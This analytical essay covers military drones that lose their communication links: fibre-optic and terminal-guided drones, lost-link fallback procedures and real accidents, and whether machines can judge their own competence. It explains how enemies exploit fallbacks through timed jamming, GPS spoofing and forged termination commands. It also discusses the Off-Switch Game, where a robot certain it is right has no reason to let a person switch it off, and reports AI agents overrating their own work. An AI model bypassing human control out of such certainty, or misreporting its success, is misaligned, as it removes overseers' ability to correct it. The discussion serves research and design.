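Russia adopted fibre-optic drones on a large scale in 2024 and took Ukraine by surprise, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Much of their early use was in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had invaded. The Atlantic Council says the drones helped make Ukraine's position there unsustainable, and reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in the sector. Many of Ukraine's losses were supply trucks and personnel carriers. Russia also sent large numbers of troops to Kursk, including North Koreans, so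 the vehicle losses alone don't measure the drones' effect.

Fibre drones have limited range. Most Ukrainian units fly them to 15 to 25 km, according to Ukrainska Pravda, and some are learning to work at 40 to 50 km. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km*, reported that a Chinese company is already selling reels of up to 100 km on the Russian market. But a drone has to carry all its fibre, and an ordinary spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less weight for explosives or the battery. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, relayed a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, that a cable reduces both a drone's warhead and its range. Russian commanders evidently accept these limits. In November 2026 Beskrestnov reported that they had increased their use of Molniya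 attack drones on fibre, flying at about 50 metres, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

The fibre is also fragile. To save weight, manufacturers use it bare, without the sheath that protects an internet cable, and a kink or an uneven winding ruins the spool. One Ukrainian drone chief told Ukrainska Pravda that when his unit had to assemble drones and spools from separate suppliers, many crashed for no obvious reason. Soldiers still reported trouble with the fibre unwinding in flight. Others said in CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* that the drones take a long time to prepare and that discarded cable wraps around vehicle wheels. If the fibre snaps, the drone cannot regain its link, whereas a jammed radio may reconnect once the drone moves.

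Estimates of the share of drones that now fly on fibre-optic cable vary widely. In January 2026 a Ukrainian military analyst told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front. In April, StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, but did not explain the basis for these figures. By September, the share in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70%, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026).

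Deliveries are a firmer basis for estimating fibre's share because the defence ministry counts them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reported that the ministry received 374,000 fibre drones through its procurement agency in 2025, and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. Monthly deliveries therefore rose from about 31,000 to about 86,000. The 2025 total equals roughly 8% of the 4.5 million FPV drones that the Australian Army Research Centre says Ukraine's industry was producing each year. The 2026 pace, if it held, would come to about an eighth of the 8 million that the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says industry can now build. Both shares are probably too low, since units also buy fibre drones themselves, and one brigade's drone chief said direct state supply met at most a third of demand.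 Fibre drones are probably still a minority of the national fleet, but a large and fast-growing one.

An army can often keep a human pilot in control of a drone despite heavy jamming if the target is within about 25 km. That weakens the case for autonomy at short range, but it doesn't solve the problem for a Reaper hundreds of miles from its airfield.

### Terminal guidance

The other popular answer is to build drones that can lose the link in the last part of the flight. The pilot flies the drone by video until the target comes into view, then marks it on the screen. From then on, software on the drone can track the target without radio or GPS. It stores the marked patch of the image as a template, and in each new frame it searches near the target's last position for the best match. It then measures how far the match is from the point the drone is steering towards, and the autopilot turns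 to close the gap. This cycle repeats many times a second. The software has to keep updating the template because the target appears larger and changes shape as the drone approaches.

Software that locks on to a target works over short distances. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the range at which software can recognise a target grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers 1 km in 40 seconds. In the worked example, the jamming was 90 times stronger than the commands when the drone was 5 km from the jammer. If the link fails there and the jammer is beside the target, the drone would need another way to navigate for 4 km before it could lock on at 1 km.

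Bondar reports that guidance not dependent on constant manual control raised hit rates from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She summarises this as a three- to fourfold gain, though those ranges imply anything from 3.5 to eight times. If the baseline is instead RUSI's estimate that 20–40% of FPV drones reach their targets, the gain would be about two- to fourfold.

The size of the gain also depends on which flights count as attempts. Suppose that 100 drones take off, half lose contact before the pilot can lock on, and three-quarters of the rest hit. The software has worked 75% of the time, but only 37 or 38 of the 100 drones have hit anything. Bondar also notes that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces may accept a hit within a reasonable radius. Some of the improvement comes from the software taking over from unskilled pilots, which would help even without jamming. The claim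 that the software helps is convincing, because a pilot who loses the picture in the last few seconds will usually miss, but the 70 to 80% figure is a field estimate based on favourable counting.

Figures from early 2026 are similar. The TFL-1, a guidance module costing about $50 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, reportedly raises strike success by up to four times over manual control. The Bumblebee, a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, has a reported direct-hit rate above 70%. As with the earlier figures, it is unclear which flights were counted.

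Armies adopted the technology more slowly than one would expect from the hit rates. Guided models made up only about 0.5% of Ukraine's drone purchases when Bondar estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half, or about a million drones, in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). In February 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues still described AI at the front as performing narrow functions, such as terminal guidance and route correction, while people kept control of lethal decisions.

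The software fails in ways a pilot might not. Smoke can hide the target, or the tracker can switch to a similar object next to it. Recognition software can recognize some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but Bondar says it needs a constant supply of new battlefield data to keep up as the enemy changes them. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) adds that these drones still need an operator to identify the target and people to retrain the model for unfamiliar surroundings. Once the link is lost, nobody can correct a bad lock or call off the attack, which also raises legal questions.

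Terminal guidance is therefore good evidence that a machine should be able to finish a task without its link, but weak evidence for fuller autonomy, because the pilot has already chosen the target and the drone only steers towards it. The hit rates also provide no evidence about self-assessment, since a simple tracker flies as steadily towards the wrong vehicle as towards the right one.

### Fitting command to the links that remain

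One objection to the whole argument is that forces shouldn't expect to lose their links for long or over a wide area. A jammer covers a limited area, works only while it transmits, and reveals its position by transmitting. The Oktava jammer, for example, was a local obstacle that Russian drones flew around. If most denial is like that, a force will nearly always have some working links and could organise itself around them.

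In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) turned this idea into a method. Patt is the analyst who later told Congress about Excalibur, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the study. They expect communications to be "contested and often denied", and argue that the Pentagon's networks have failed partly because planners first drew the command structure they wanted and then tried to build links to support it everywhere. Their alternative, "Context-Centric C3" (command, control and communications), fits the command structure to the links available, so commanders control whichever forces they can communicate with at the time.

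A commander sets the tasks and estimates the enemy's strength. Software works out which units are in contact and limits the list to what one person can manage. The commander decides which of these units to make available, and each one, manned or unmanned, submits a bid based on factors such as its position, speed and condition. The software assembles the bids into possible plans, and the commander picks one. Other software runs the network, trading capacity against reach and delay to keep the most important connections up. Units that are too hard to reach drop out of the plan.

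The study also covers junior officers who lose contact with headquarters. Under American doctrine, they are already supposed to use their initiative, a practice called mission command. Clark and colleagues think this works badly without a planning staff, because an officer under pressure will fall back on habits that the enemy can predict. Their planning software is meant to make up for the missing staff. Clark and Patt later made a similar case about the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, in *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*. They compared a good communications system to a good supply system, which provides what forces need when they need it.

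Three wargames tested the idea by comparing how conventionally organised American forces and forces using the new method performed in possible future conflicts. The games gave evidence of many of the expected benefits, such as more simultaneous actions and faster decisions. But the designers had to assume how well communications would work, so the games can't show that enough links would survive. The players also tended to accept the software's plans without much analysis, partly because the game heavily simplified the forces.

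The method doesn't address what an unmanned vehicle should do when it can't be reached. Leaving it out of the plan solves the commander's problem, but an aircraft already in the air still has to do something. If it's one of twenty cheap drones, it can fly home and another can take its place, but if it's the only aircraft that can see the target, the plan has lost what it needed most. Local denial is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an enemy will put its jammers next to whatever it most wants to protect.

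Even a short outage can make a mission fail. A patrol aircraft can lose its link for ten minutes and continue on its route, but an FPV drone that loses its link for the last five seconds of a dive will probably miss. *Supporting command and control for land forces on a data rich battlefield* makes a related distinction between commanding a force, which can tolerate long delays, and controlling weapons, which can't. It also warns that fast, high-capacity links often use an unacceptable amount of power, so the connections that weapons need are among the hardest to maintain.

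Clark and colleagues make the better case about missions where delay is tolerable and one unit can replace another. These include surveillance from outside the enemy's reach, supply runs, and patrols by large numbers of cheap drones. Attacks near the front line don't need much autonomy either, since a fibre-optic cable or a few seconds of terminal guidance will usually do. A long-range strike on a refinery needs accurate navigation and a way past the air defences, but the refinery doesn't move, so a stored route and a picture of the target may be enough.

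The case for autonomy is strongest when a machine must spend hours out of any commander's reach and the situation can change in the meantime. An underwater drone tracking a ship is in this position even in peacetime. An aircraft sent deep into defended airspace to find mobile missile launchers is in the same position. The launchers may have moved since take-off and may now be parked beside something the aircraft must not hit. A relay or satellite could restore contact for part of the flight, but a commander who relies on it risks letting the enemy choose when contact ends.

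## What does an unmanned vehicle do when its link is lost?

An unmanned aircraft that stops receiving commands almost always follows a lost-link procedure that people wrote beforehand. The flight computer detects the loss, waits, tries to reconnect, and then starts a preset action. According to a NASA paper by Fern and colleagues, the aircraft usually flies back to base, where the crew can regain control over a line-of-sight link. It may instead loiter (circle in one place), continue the mission, land, or crash deliberately.

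The Pentagon briefing *How ISR Complements Precision Weapons & The Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (Weatherington, 2013) lists recognising lost communication and returning to base among the autonomous functions of unmanned aircraft. But an aircraft that carries out the one response its crew stored is automated rather than autonomous, because it doesn't choose between courses of action.

### From missing signal to preset action

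A control radio normally keeps transmitting even when the pilot isn't moving the controls, so the aircraft's computer can treat silence as a fault. A timer keeps brief interruptions from starting the lost-link procedure. When an aircraft banks, its own body can block the antenna for a moment, and a very short timer would start the procedure in every steep turn. But an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second with a 30-second timer covers 1.5 km before it responds, and if it is heading towards a jammer, the interference gets stronger all the way.

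The radios try to reconnect while the timer runs, and the crew keeps trying after it expires. In September 2017, a crew lost the satellite link to an MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, within a minute of taking control. The crew worked through a checklist, brought in maintenance staff, and asked radar controllers and a nearby fighter to search the aircraft's expected route, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*.

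That route was the Predator's "emergency mission". The pilot enters it, and the aircraft should fly it by itself once the link fails. Smaller drones often follow the manufacturer's default. Schubarth (2016) describes the default in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. The drone climbs or descends to a set altitude and flies to the GPS position where its operator armed it for take-off. A helicopter then lands, and an aeroplane circles the spot. The operator can also program the drone to finish its task first, such as a mapping survey.

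The lost-link procedure starts only if the aircraft stops receiving commands. In a 2016 accident, a Predator's downlink failed while its uplink kept working, so the crew had unreliable flight data. Because the aircraft was still receiving commands, it never began its emergency mission, and the pilot's commands put it into a spin. US Air Force investigators blamed the accident on the crew's failure to carry out the lost-downlink checklist.

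Reconnecting can also be dangerous. In August 2023 an MQ-9 lost its uplink just as it touched down in Japan, and it automatically climbed away for another attempt. It stalled four seconds after the uplink returned and hit the runway 21 seconds after leaving it. US Air Force investigators blamed the lost uplink and the crew, who had not followed the go-around procedure or checked the throttle and pitch settings. Presumably the levers in the ground station were still set for landing when the aircraft began to respond to them again.

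### What the script assumes

Flying home requires a known position. TacLink C2's *Drone Lost Link Fail Safe Configuration*, a vendor's guide, warns that a drone with poor GPS reception may be unable to locate home when the procedure starts. Inertial navigation helps only for a while, and even the high-end system in the Australian flight trial was 19.3 km off after 365 km. With that error, a pilot might recognise the coast and correct course, but an autopilot that lands at stored coordinates would try to land in the wrong place.

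The script also works only if the aircraft has enough fuel. The longest it can loiter is its remaining flying time minus the time it needs to get home, which is distance divided by ground speed. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h, is 150 km from base and has two hours of fuel left. In still air the trip takes an hour and a half, so the drone can wait 30 minutes for the link to return. Against a 40 km/h headwind it covers only 60 km in an hour, so it comes down 30 km short even if it turns back at once. A loitering time that the crew set for still air before take-off could therefore leave the drone without enough fuel to get home in a headwind.

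A straight line home may cross a ridge higher than the preset altitude, or an airway full of other traffic. According to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear only if they know what the drone will do, which is harder to predict because manufacturers and operators use different procedures. Fern and colleagues report that, when they wrote their paper, the Federal Aviation Administration worked around this by agreeing a separate procedure for each aircraft and mission.

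A vehicle's home may move while it is away. A ship steaming at 20 knots is 37 km from the launch point after an hour. Instructions from Topcon, a maker of survey drones, explain how to set a new home position in flight. This requires a working link, so the stored position is only as recent as the last update before the outage.

The following table sets the usual actions against four situations.

| Action | Short outage, GPS working | Long outage, GPS working | GPS lost too | Enemy is causing the outage |
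| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loiter | Good, since the link may return | Uses up the fuel needed to get home | Drifts away from its station | Stays within the enemy's reach |
| Return to base | Gives up the mission needlessly | Good if fuel, route and base are all sound | Misses the base | Lets the enemy end the mission at will |
| Continue the mission | Good | Good while the orders are still valid | Searches or surveys the wrong place | Keeps the mission going, perhaps towards the jammer |
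| Land at once | Strands the aircraft needlessly | Good over open, friendly ground | Possible, but on unknown ground | May hand over the aircraft |
| End the flight | Destroys a sound aircraft | A last resort to protect people elsewhere | Stops it straying, but the crash site is uncertain | Does the enemy's work |

No single response to a lost link is good in every situation, and the right one can change during a flight as fuel runs down or the position estimate gets worse. Whoever programs the response before take-off has to guess which situation the aircraft will be in.

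### Cases in which the fallback failed

The US Navy's QH-50 was a small unmanned helicopter that carried torpedoes from a destroyer to a submarine. The Navy bought 746 of them, according to *Innovation from the Sea* (2019), a thesis on naval drones. The QH-50 had no programmed return. If it lost the ship's signal, its flight controls moved to neutral and it hovered at its last commanded height and heading, according to the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *Systems Operation*. This "no wind" hover brought the helicopter to rest relative to the air, so a 20-knot wind would carry it about 600 metres a minute. If the signal failed while the controller had the helicopter in "memory" mode, for instance to launch a second drone, it flew on at its last speed and heading.

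According to the foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH*, the drone sent no signal back to its controller, who had to watch the radar to see whether it had turned. Many drones were lost at sea between 1963 and 1969. Navy Matters, a blog, attributes over 80% of operational losses to single failures in electronics that had no backup. According to the thesis, the losses were due to a control system from the 1940s that the Navy rushed into service and was reluctant to upgrade. It also reports that captains grew wary of the drone and cut back on practice flights.

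In June 1966 Vice Admiral Paul Ramsey told a Senate committee that manned helicopters should do the job because "in robots, you can't build judgment". That was a fair description of an unmanned helicopter that could only hover when it lost its link. But if the blog's figure is right, a second set of electronics would have saved more of these helicopters than judgement would have.

On 13 September 2009, the crew of a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The aircraft was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a manned aircraft shot it down over a remote area, according to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan, and that its controllers regained contact at the last minute, after a fighter's missile had hit the engine.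 The Air Force's announcement left out what the crew had programmed the aircraft to do if it lost its link. Nobody would choose a lost-link route into Tajikistan, so the procedure probably either never started or did not work.

The MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter of about 3,150 pounds, is programmed to fly straight back to the airfield and land if it loses contact, according to a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. On 2 August 2010, controllers at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with one about 75 minutes into a test flight, and it flew away from the airfield instead. The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010) quotes a Navy captain as saying that it travelled 23 miles north-northwest into restricted airspace. CBS News reported that it was about 40 miles from Washington. The operators regained control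 by switching to another ground station.

The Navy told FlightGlobal that a "software anomaly" had allowed the Fire Scout to deviate from its programmed procedure. The Register also mentions an unfortunate action by a user. By then, the Fire Scout fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. A fault in a lost-link procedure can easily go unnoticed for that long because the procedure runs only after something else has failed.

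Much less is public about the RQ-170, the secret surveillance drone that Iran captured in December 2011. NATO's command in Afghanistan said operators had lost control of an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over the west of the country. Fern and colleagues list the RQ-170 and the Fire Scout as aircraft that did not follow their lost-link procedures in the way their crews expected. The United States has not published the RQ-170's procedure.

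If the Iranian claim of jamming and spoofing were true, the lost-link procedure would have led to the capture, because the aircraft would have tried to fly home and mistaken a place in Iran for its base. Encrypted GPS is one reason to doubt the claim. The aircraft almost certainly had inertial navigation as well, so the false positions would have had to shift slowly enough to stay consistent with it. A malfunction would explain the known facts just as well, since a gliding aircraft can come down fairly intact without enemy interference. The case is therefore weak evidence that anyone has captured a military drone by spoofing, but better evidence that the procedure can fail over territory where an opponent can recover the crashed aircraft.

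Several Predators never came back. One lost contact in April 2009 while carrying a Hellfire missile, and searchers later recovered the wreckage, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another release, *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), describes one that disappeared that May and was never found. In August 2017, a third lost its satellite link over south-eastern Turkey and did not attempt its emergency mission, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). The Predator that vanished two weeks later, after the crew change, left no certain trace on radar. Investigators found no fault in the cockpit and could not say why the link had failed.

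One explanation for such cases is that the fallback and the link failed together. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire in a Predator's engine compartment. The US Air Force board concluded that the fire damaged the electrical system, the datalink and the flight controls, so the aircraft couldn't fly its lost-link route. The fire caused the lost link, and a better radio or lost-link script wouldn't have saved the aircraft.

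The evidence doesn't point to a lost radio link in the Navy's 2025 drone-boat trials, though they are sometimes grouped with these accidents. According to Reuters, one boat stalled during a test off California that July, and while officials worked on a software fault, a second boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The boats were from Saronic and BlackSea. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

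StratNews Global reports that a person familiar with the trials blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The boats' intended response to such a breakdown is not public, but the collision is still relevant to the choice of fallback. Stopping is an obvious choice for a boat because it won't fall as an aircraft would, but it is safe only if the boats behind can avoid it.

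### Counting the accidents

The American military services publish reports on individual accidents, but there seems to be no official public total of accidents involving a lost link. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005) puts the historical accident rate of unmanned aircraft at ten to a hundred times that of manned military aircraft, and says the gap was closing. That rate covers accidents from every cause, including engine failure and pilot error.

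In 2014 The Washington Post reviewed more than 400 crashes of large American military drones since 2001 and reported that links had failed or faltered in more than a quarter of the worst ones. Lost links didn't necessarily cause all of those crashes, because the total would include aircraft like the Predator that caught fire. It would also leave out every flight on which the procedure worked and the drone came home, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the procedure fails.

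### How an enemy can use the fallback

An enemy who knows how a drone responds to losing its link can trigger that response by jamming the link. If the drone is programmed to return to base after a set time without a link, the enemy only has to keep jamming for that long. Thirty seconds of jamming could end a ten-hour patrol, unless the crew can turn the aircraft around once the link returns. Such a short transmission also gives the drone's side little time to locate and attack the jammer.

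The Ukrainian unit with the Oktava jammer similarly switched it on and off to trap Russian drones that turned back to regain a signal. A drone that always flies straight home is also vulnerable because the enemy can place guns along its route or follow it to the people who launched it.

False GPS signals can also change where a drone lands. If they make it calculate its position as 10 km east of where it really is, it will try to land 10 km west of home. The spoofer doesn't need to take over the datalink, because the drone's own software steers it there. Doing this deliberately and landing the aircraft intact is still as hard as the Texas experiments suggest.

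Ending the flight is the most dangerous response to trigger falsely. In March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone then in development, rolled over and dived into the California desert. It had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its controls for a spiral, as Time's *The Pentagon Capers* describes. The drone had received a termination command from testers at another military range, who were transmitting on the same frequency and didn't know it was close enough to receive the signal. An enemy who could forge the command would get the same result.

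The QH-50 was vulnerable to a similar accident. Its control signals carried an address so that one ship could fly several drones, but a second transmitter on the same frequency could still trigger the helicopter's lost-signal hover or send it false commands.

Encryption and authentication are the usual defenses against forged commands. The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap set a goal of datalinks that could better prevent "interception, interference, jamming, and hijacking". Encryption and authentication would have protected the Global Hawk if the termination command had gone through the same checks. But they can't stop an enemy from triggering a lost-link procedure, because the procedure starts when the signal is lost, and a receiver can't authenticate the absence of a signal.

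Designers can instead make an aircraft's response to a lost link less useful to the enemy. The aircraft could resume its mission if the link returns soon enough, and stop waiting for a signal after the signal has dropped and returned several times, which would defeat the trick with the Oktava. It could return by one of several stored routes. It could also stop relying on GPS whenever the datalink fails, since the same enemy may be attacking both. It would then fly home using inertial sensors and cameras, though its navigation error would grow along the way.

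Air traffic controllers want a drone to do the same thing every time it loses its link, which conflicts with varying the route. Predictability also matters in a war zone, where an aircraft's own side may shoot it down if it appears on an unexpected course. The crew can reduce this risk by giving friendly controllers the list of routes before take-off, but an aircraft that picks a route after losing contact can't transmit its choice to them.

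Continuing the mission reduces the enemy's reason for jamming more than any other response. The risk is modest for an aircraft that photographs a fixed list of places, because it would have flown the same route anyway, and the crew can set a time limit after which it returns home. The risk is greater for an aircraft that has to search or carries weapons, because the situation may change while nobody can reach it. A better script could base the choice on fuel, position error and the length of the outage, all of which the aircraft can measure or estimate. A rule based on whether the aircraft is still doing its task properly is much harder to write, because the aircraft would have to assess its own performance.

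## Why would a machine that cannot reach its operator need to judge its own competence?

If an aircraft's recognition software starts to confuse tractors with missile launchers, every gauge still reads normally, so a stored script has nothing to respond to. An operator watching the video might notice the mistake. The argument for self-assessment starts from the flights on which no operator is watching:

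1. The machine will eventually meet conditions that its designers did not foresee.
2. In some of those conditions it will make errors.
3. An operator with a working link can catch some of the errors.
4. Without a link, nobody can catch them.
5. The machine must therefore detect the errors itself, or the people who sent it must accept them.

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Pentagon, observed in its study of autonomy that a company can automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to people. But it warned that in contested environments, where the link to the operator may be lost, using people to make up for a machine's limits "may prove challenging (or impossible)". *FlyKites* (2025), a paper on exploring with a team of robots, counts a request for help as met only if a chain of robots connects the one in trouble to the operator for as long as the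 help takes. It notes that related work often assumes such a chain exists.

Commanders can accept the machine's errors if they find a way to make them rare or limit the damage, or they can put a person on board to catch them. Self-assessment has to do better than these alternatives. Whether it does depends on how the errors arise and how much damage they do.

### Unforeseen conditions

According to the Board, companies can often arrange the surroundings to suit the machine, but on many military missions the machine has to work in the surroundings as they are. An enemy will also try to deceive it. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, add sources of difficulty that don't involve an enemy, such as the simplifications designers make so that the software runs fast enough. They expect such factors to push any autonomous system past its limits at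 some point, and say these systems generally lack awareness of their own competence.

Bad weather is a well-studied example. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that software for locating objects in three dimensions gives unreliable confidence estimates in heavy rain or snow. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an object detector trained on one collection of street images and tested on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. Missed objects make self-assessment difficult because a detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it reports. A drone that overlooks a bus beside its target may have a high score for the target and no score for the bus.

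### A worked example

A working link can hide a machine's poor self-assessment, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the machine gains 10 points for completing a task, loses 90 for failing, and gets 0 for falling back on a safer behaviour. While the link works, it can ask its operator. It loses 1 point for asking, and we assume for now that the operator stops every failure. The machine's true chance of success is 0.7, but it estimates 0.95.

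With a link to its operator, the machine compares three options using its estimated 0.95 chance of success. Proceeding appears to be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. Asking appears to be worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, since the operator turns each failure into a fallback. Falling back is worth 0, so the machine asks. The true chance of success is 0.7, so asking is actually worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 on average, and the error in the estimate does no harm.

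Without a link, the machine can only proceed or fall back. Proceeding still appears to be worth 5, so it proceeds, but the true average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 90 = −20. If it had correctly estimated its chance of success at 0.7, it would have fallen back. With the same software and task, losing the link turns an average gain of 6 into an average loss of 20.

| Link | Machine's estimate | Action | True average result |
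| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | 0.95 | Asks | +6 |
| Lost | 0.95 | Proceeds | −20 |
| Lost | 0.7 | Falls back | 0 |
| Working | Above 0.989 | Proceeds without asking | −20 |

The general rule follows from comparing the two options that remain without a link. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of success, C the cost of failure and F the value of falling back. Proceeding is better when

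pV − (1 − p)C > F

which rearranges to

p > (F + C) / (V + C)

With the numbers above, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.9, because a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good.

The threshold falls when the fallback gets worse. If falling back means landing where the enemy will capture the aircraft, F might be −30, and the threshold drops to 60/100, or 0.6. A machine whose true chance of success is 0.7 should then continue, because an average loss of 20 is better than a certain loss of 30. The overconfident machine and the accurate one now make the same choice, because better self-assessment helps only when it moves the estimate across the threshold.

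This also explains why military writers sometimes recommend more freedom for a machine that has lost contact, even though the argument for self-assessment seems to support more caution. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a hypothetical unmanned ground vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier away from a battle. When it enters a communication "dark zone", it relaxes some of its mission constraints and weighs its options against the commander's intent. Stopping to wait for orders could kill the soldier, so F is very low and so is the threshold. For an armed drone that can fly home safely, F is close to zero, so the same formula gives a higher threshold and the drone should be more cautious.

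The last row of the table comes from comparing asking with proceeding. Asking the operator avoids a loss of 90 on the fraction of attempts that would fail, 1 − p, but asking carries a loss of 1. Asking is therefore better when 90(1 − p) > 1, or when p is below about 0.989. A machine whose estimate of p is higher than that will not ask, even when its operator is available. A working link thus protects against moderate but not extreme overconfidence, unless the operator is watching anyway or the designers require the machine to ask.

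*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reached a similar result for a robot that can either let a person switch it off or bypass that person. The robot has an incentive to leave the switch working if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is at least somewhat rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved that when the person sometimes chooses badly, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain what the person wants. The drone is uncertain about its own ability rather than a person's wishes, but the calculation is much the same, because deferring has a disadvantage that a machine certain it is right has no reason to accept.

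### What calibration adds

The machine with the estimate of 0.95 is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated machine should succeed in nine out of ten cases to which it gives 90% confidence. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, explains that researchers usually study calibration in the conditions the detector was trained for, and that in new conditions the scores often become too high or too low. Correcting them normally requires examples from the new conditions with known answers, and a drone that is out of contact has nobody to supply those answers.

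An error as large as the 25 percentage points in the worked example is realistic for some software. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to AI agents built on three models from late 2025. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73% and the success rate was 35%, a gap of 38 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%, a gap of 55 points. Programming is a different task from flying a drone, so these figures don't apply to drones, but they show that a capable system can be a poor judge of its own work.

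Good calibration is not enough. Suppose nine flights in ten take place in familiar conditions, where the drone succeeds 97% of the time, and the tenth in unfamiliar conditions, where it succeeds 70% of the time. If the drone reports its overall success rate of 94.3% on every flight, it is perfectly calibrated across all its flights. But 94.3% is above the 90% threshold, so the drone always proceeds, even in unfamiliar conditions, where it should fall back.

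With the original values, always proceeding earns an average of 4.3 per flight. A drone that could tell the two conditions apart would earn 7 on each familiar flight and 0 on the others, for an average of 6.3. The gain of 2 comes entirely from telling good cases from bad ones, which researchers call discrimination.

Kaddour and colleagues' results include a real example of this problem. They corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a standard formula that maps each stated confidence to a more accurate one. This cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01. But the formula kept the estimates in the same order, which was poor. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the model had given the correct one higher confidence only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

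*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but consistently higher than their success rate. A rule such as "proceed above 0.9" needs confidence that both ranks cases well and matches the success rate, because inflated numbers will put too many cases above the threshold.

Training can make a machine better at judging its own competence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small language model for stating, at each step of a simulated task, a confidence that matched the eventual outcome. Training cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at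 the same task. A drone needs that second ability if conditions deteriorate after take-off.

Imperfect self-assessment can do harm. Suppose the drone in the example detects half of the unfamiliar flights and falls back during those, which saves an average of 1 per flight. If it also falls back unnecessarily on more than about 16% of the familiar flights, it loses more than it saves, and commanders would do better to switch the self-assessment off. Whether a method does more good than harm depends on how the machine detects its limits, which the next section explains.

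### Operators miss errors too

The example assumed that the operator stops every failure. If the operator misses some, each missed failure lowers the payoff by 90. With a true success rate of 0.7, the expected payoff from asking is 6 − 27 × (the share of failures missed), which falls to zero when the operator misses about 22%. If the operator misses more than that, asking does worse than letting a calibrated machine fall back, even over a perfect link.

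In some conditions, people are easily talked out of a correct judgement. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. In each trial, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then had to remember how one image had been marked, and a robot agreed or disagreed at random. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%.

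Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found less deference to AI in a task where people could check the answer. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft. In the easier rounds, where the features that distinguished friend from enemy were visible, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Across the experiment, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%.

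The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing. People can apparently use honest information about reliability. But an operator on a poor link may be more like Holbrook's participants, who had to rely on a brief look at an image, than like the cadets, who could compare an aircraft with a guide.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot in tunnels. Novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover by itself. The Defense Science Board warned that people are bad at diagnosing what has gone wrong when they must suddenly take over from a machine, and an operator whose link returns after twenty minutes is in that position.

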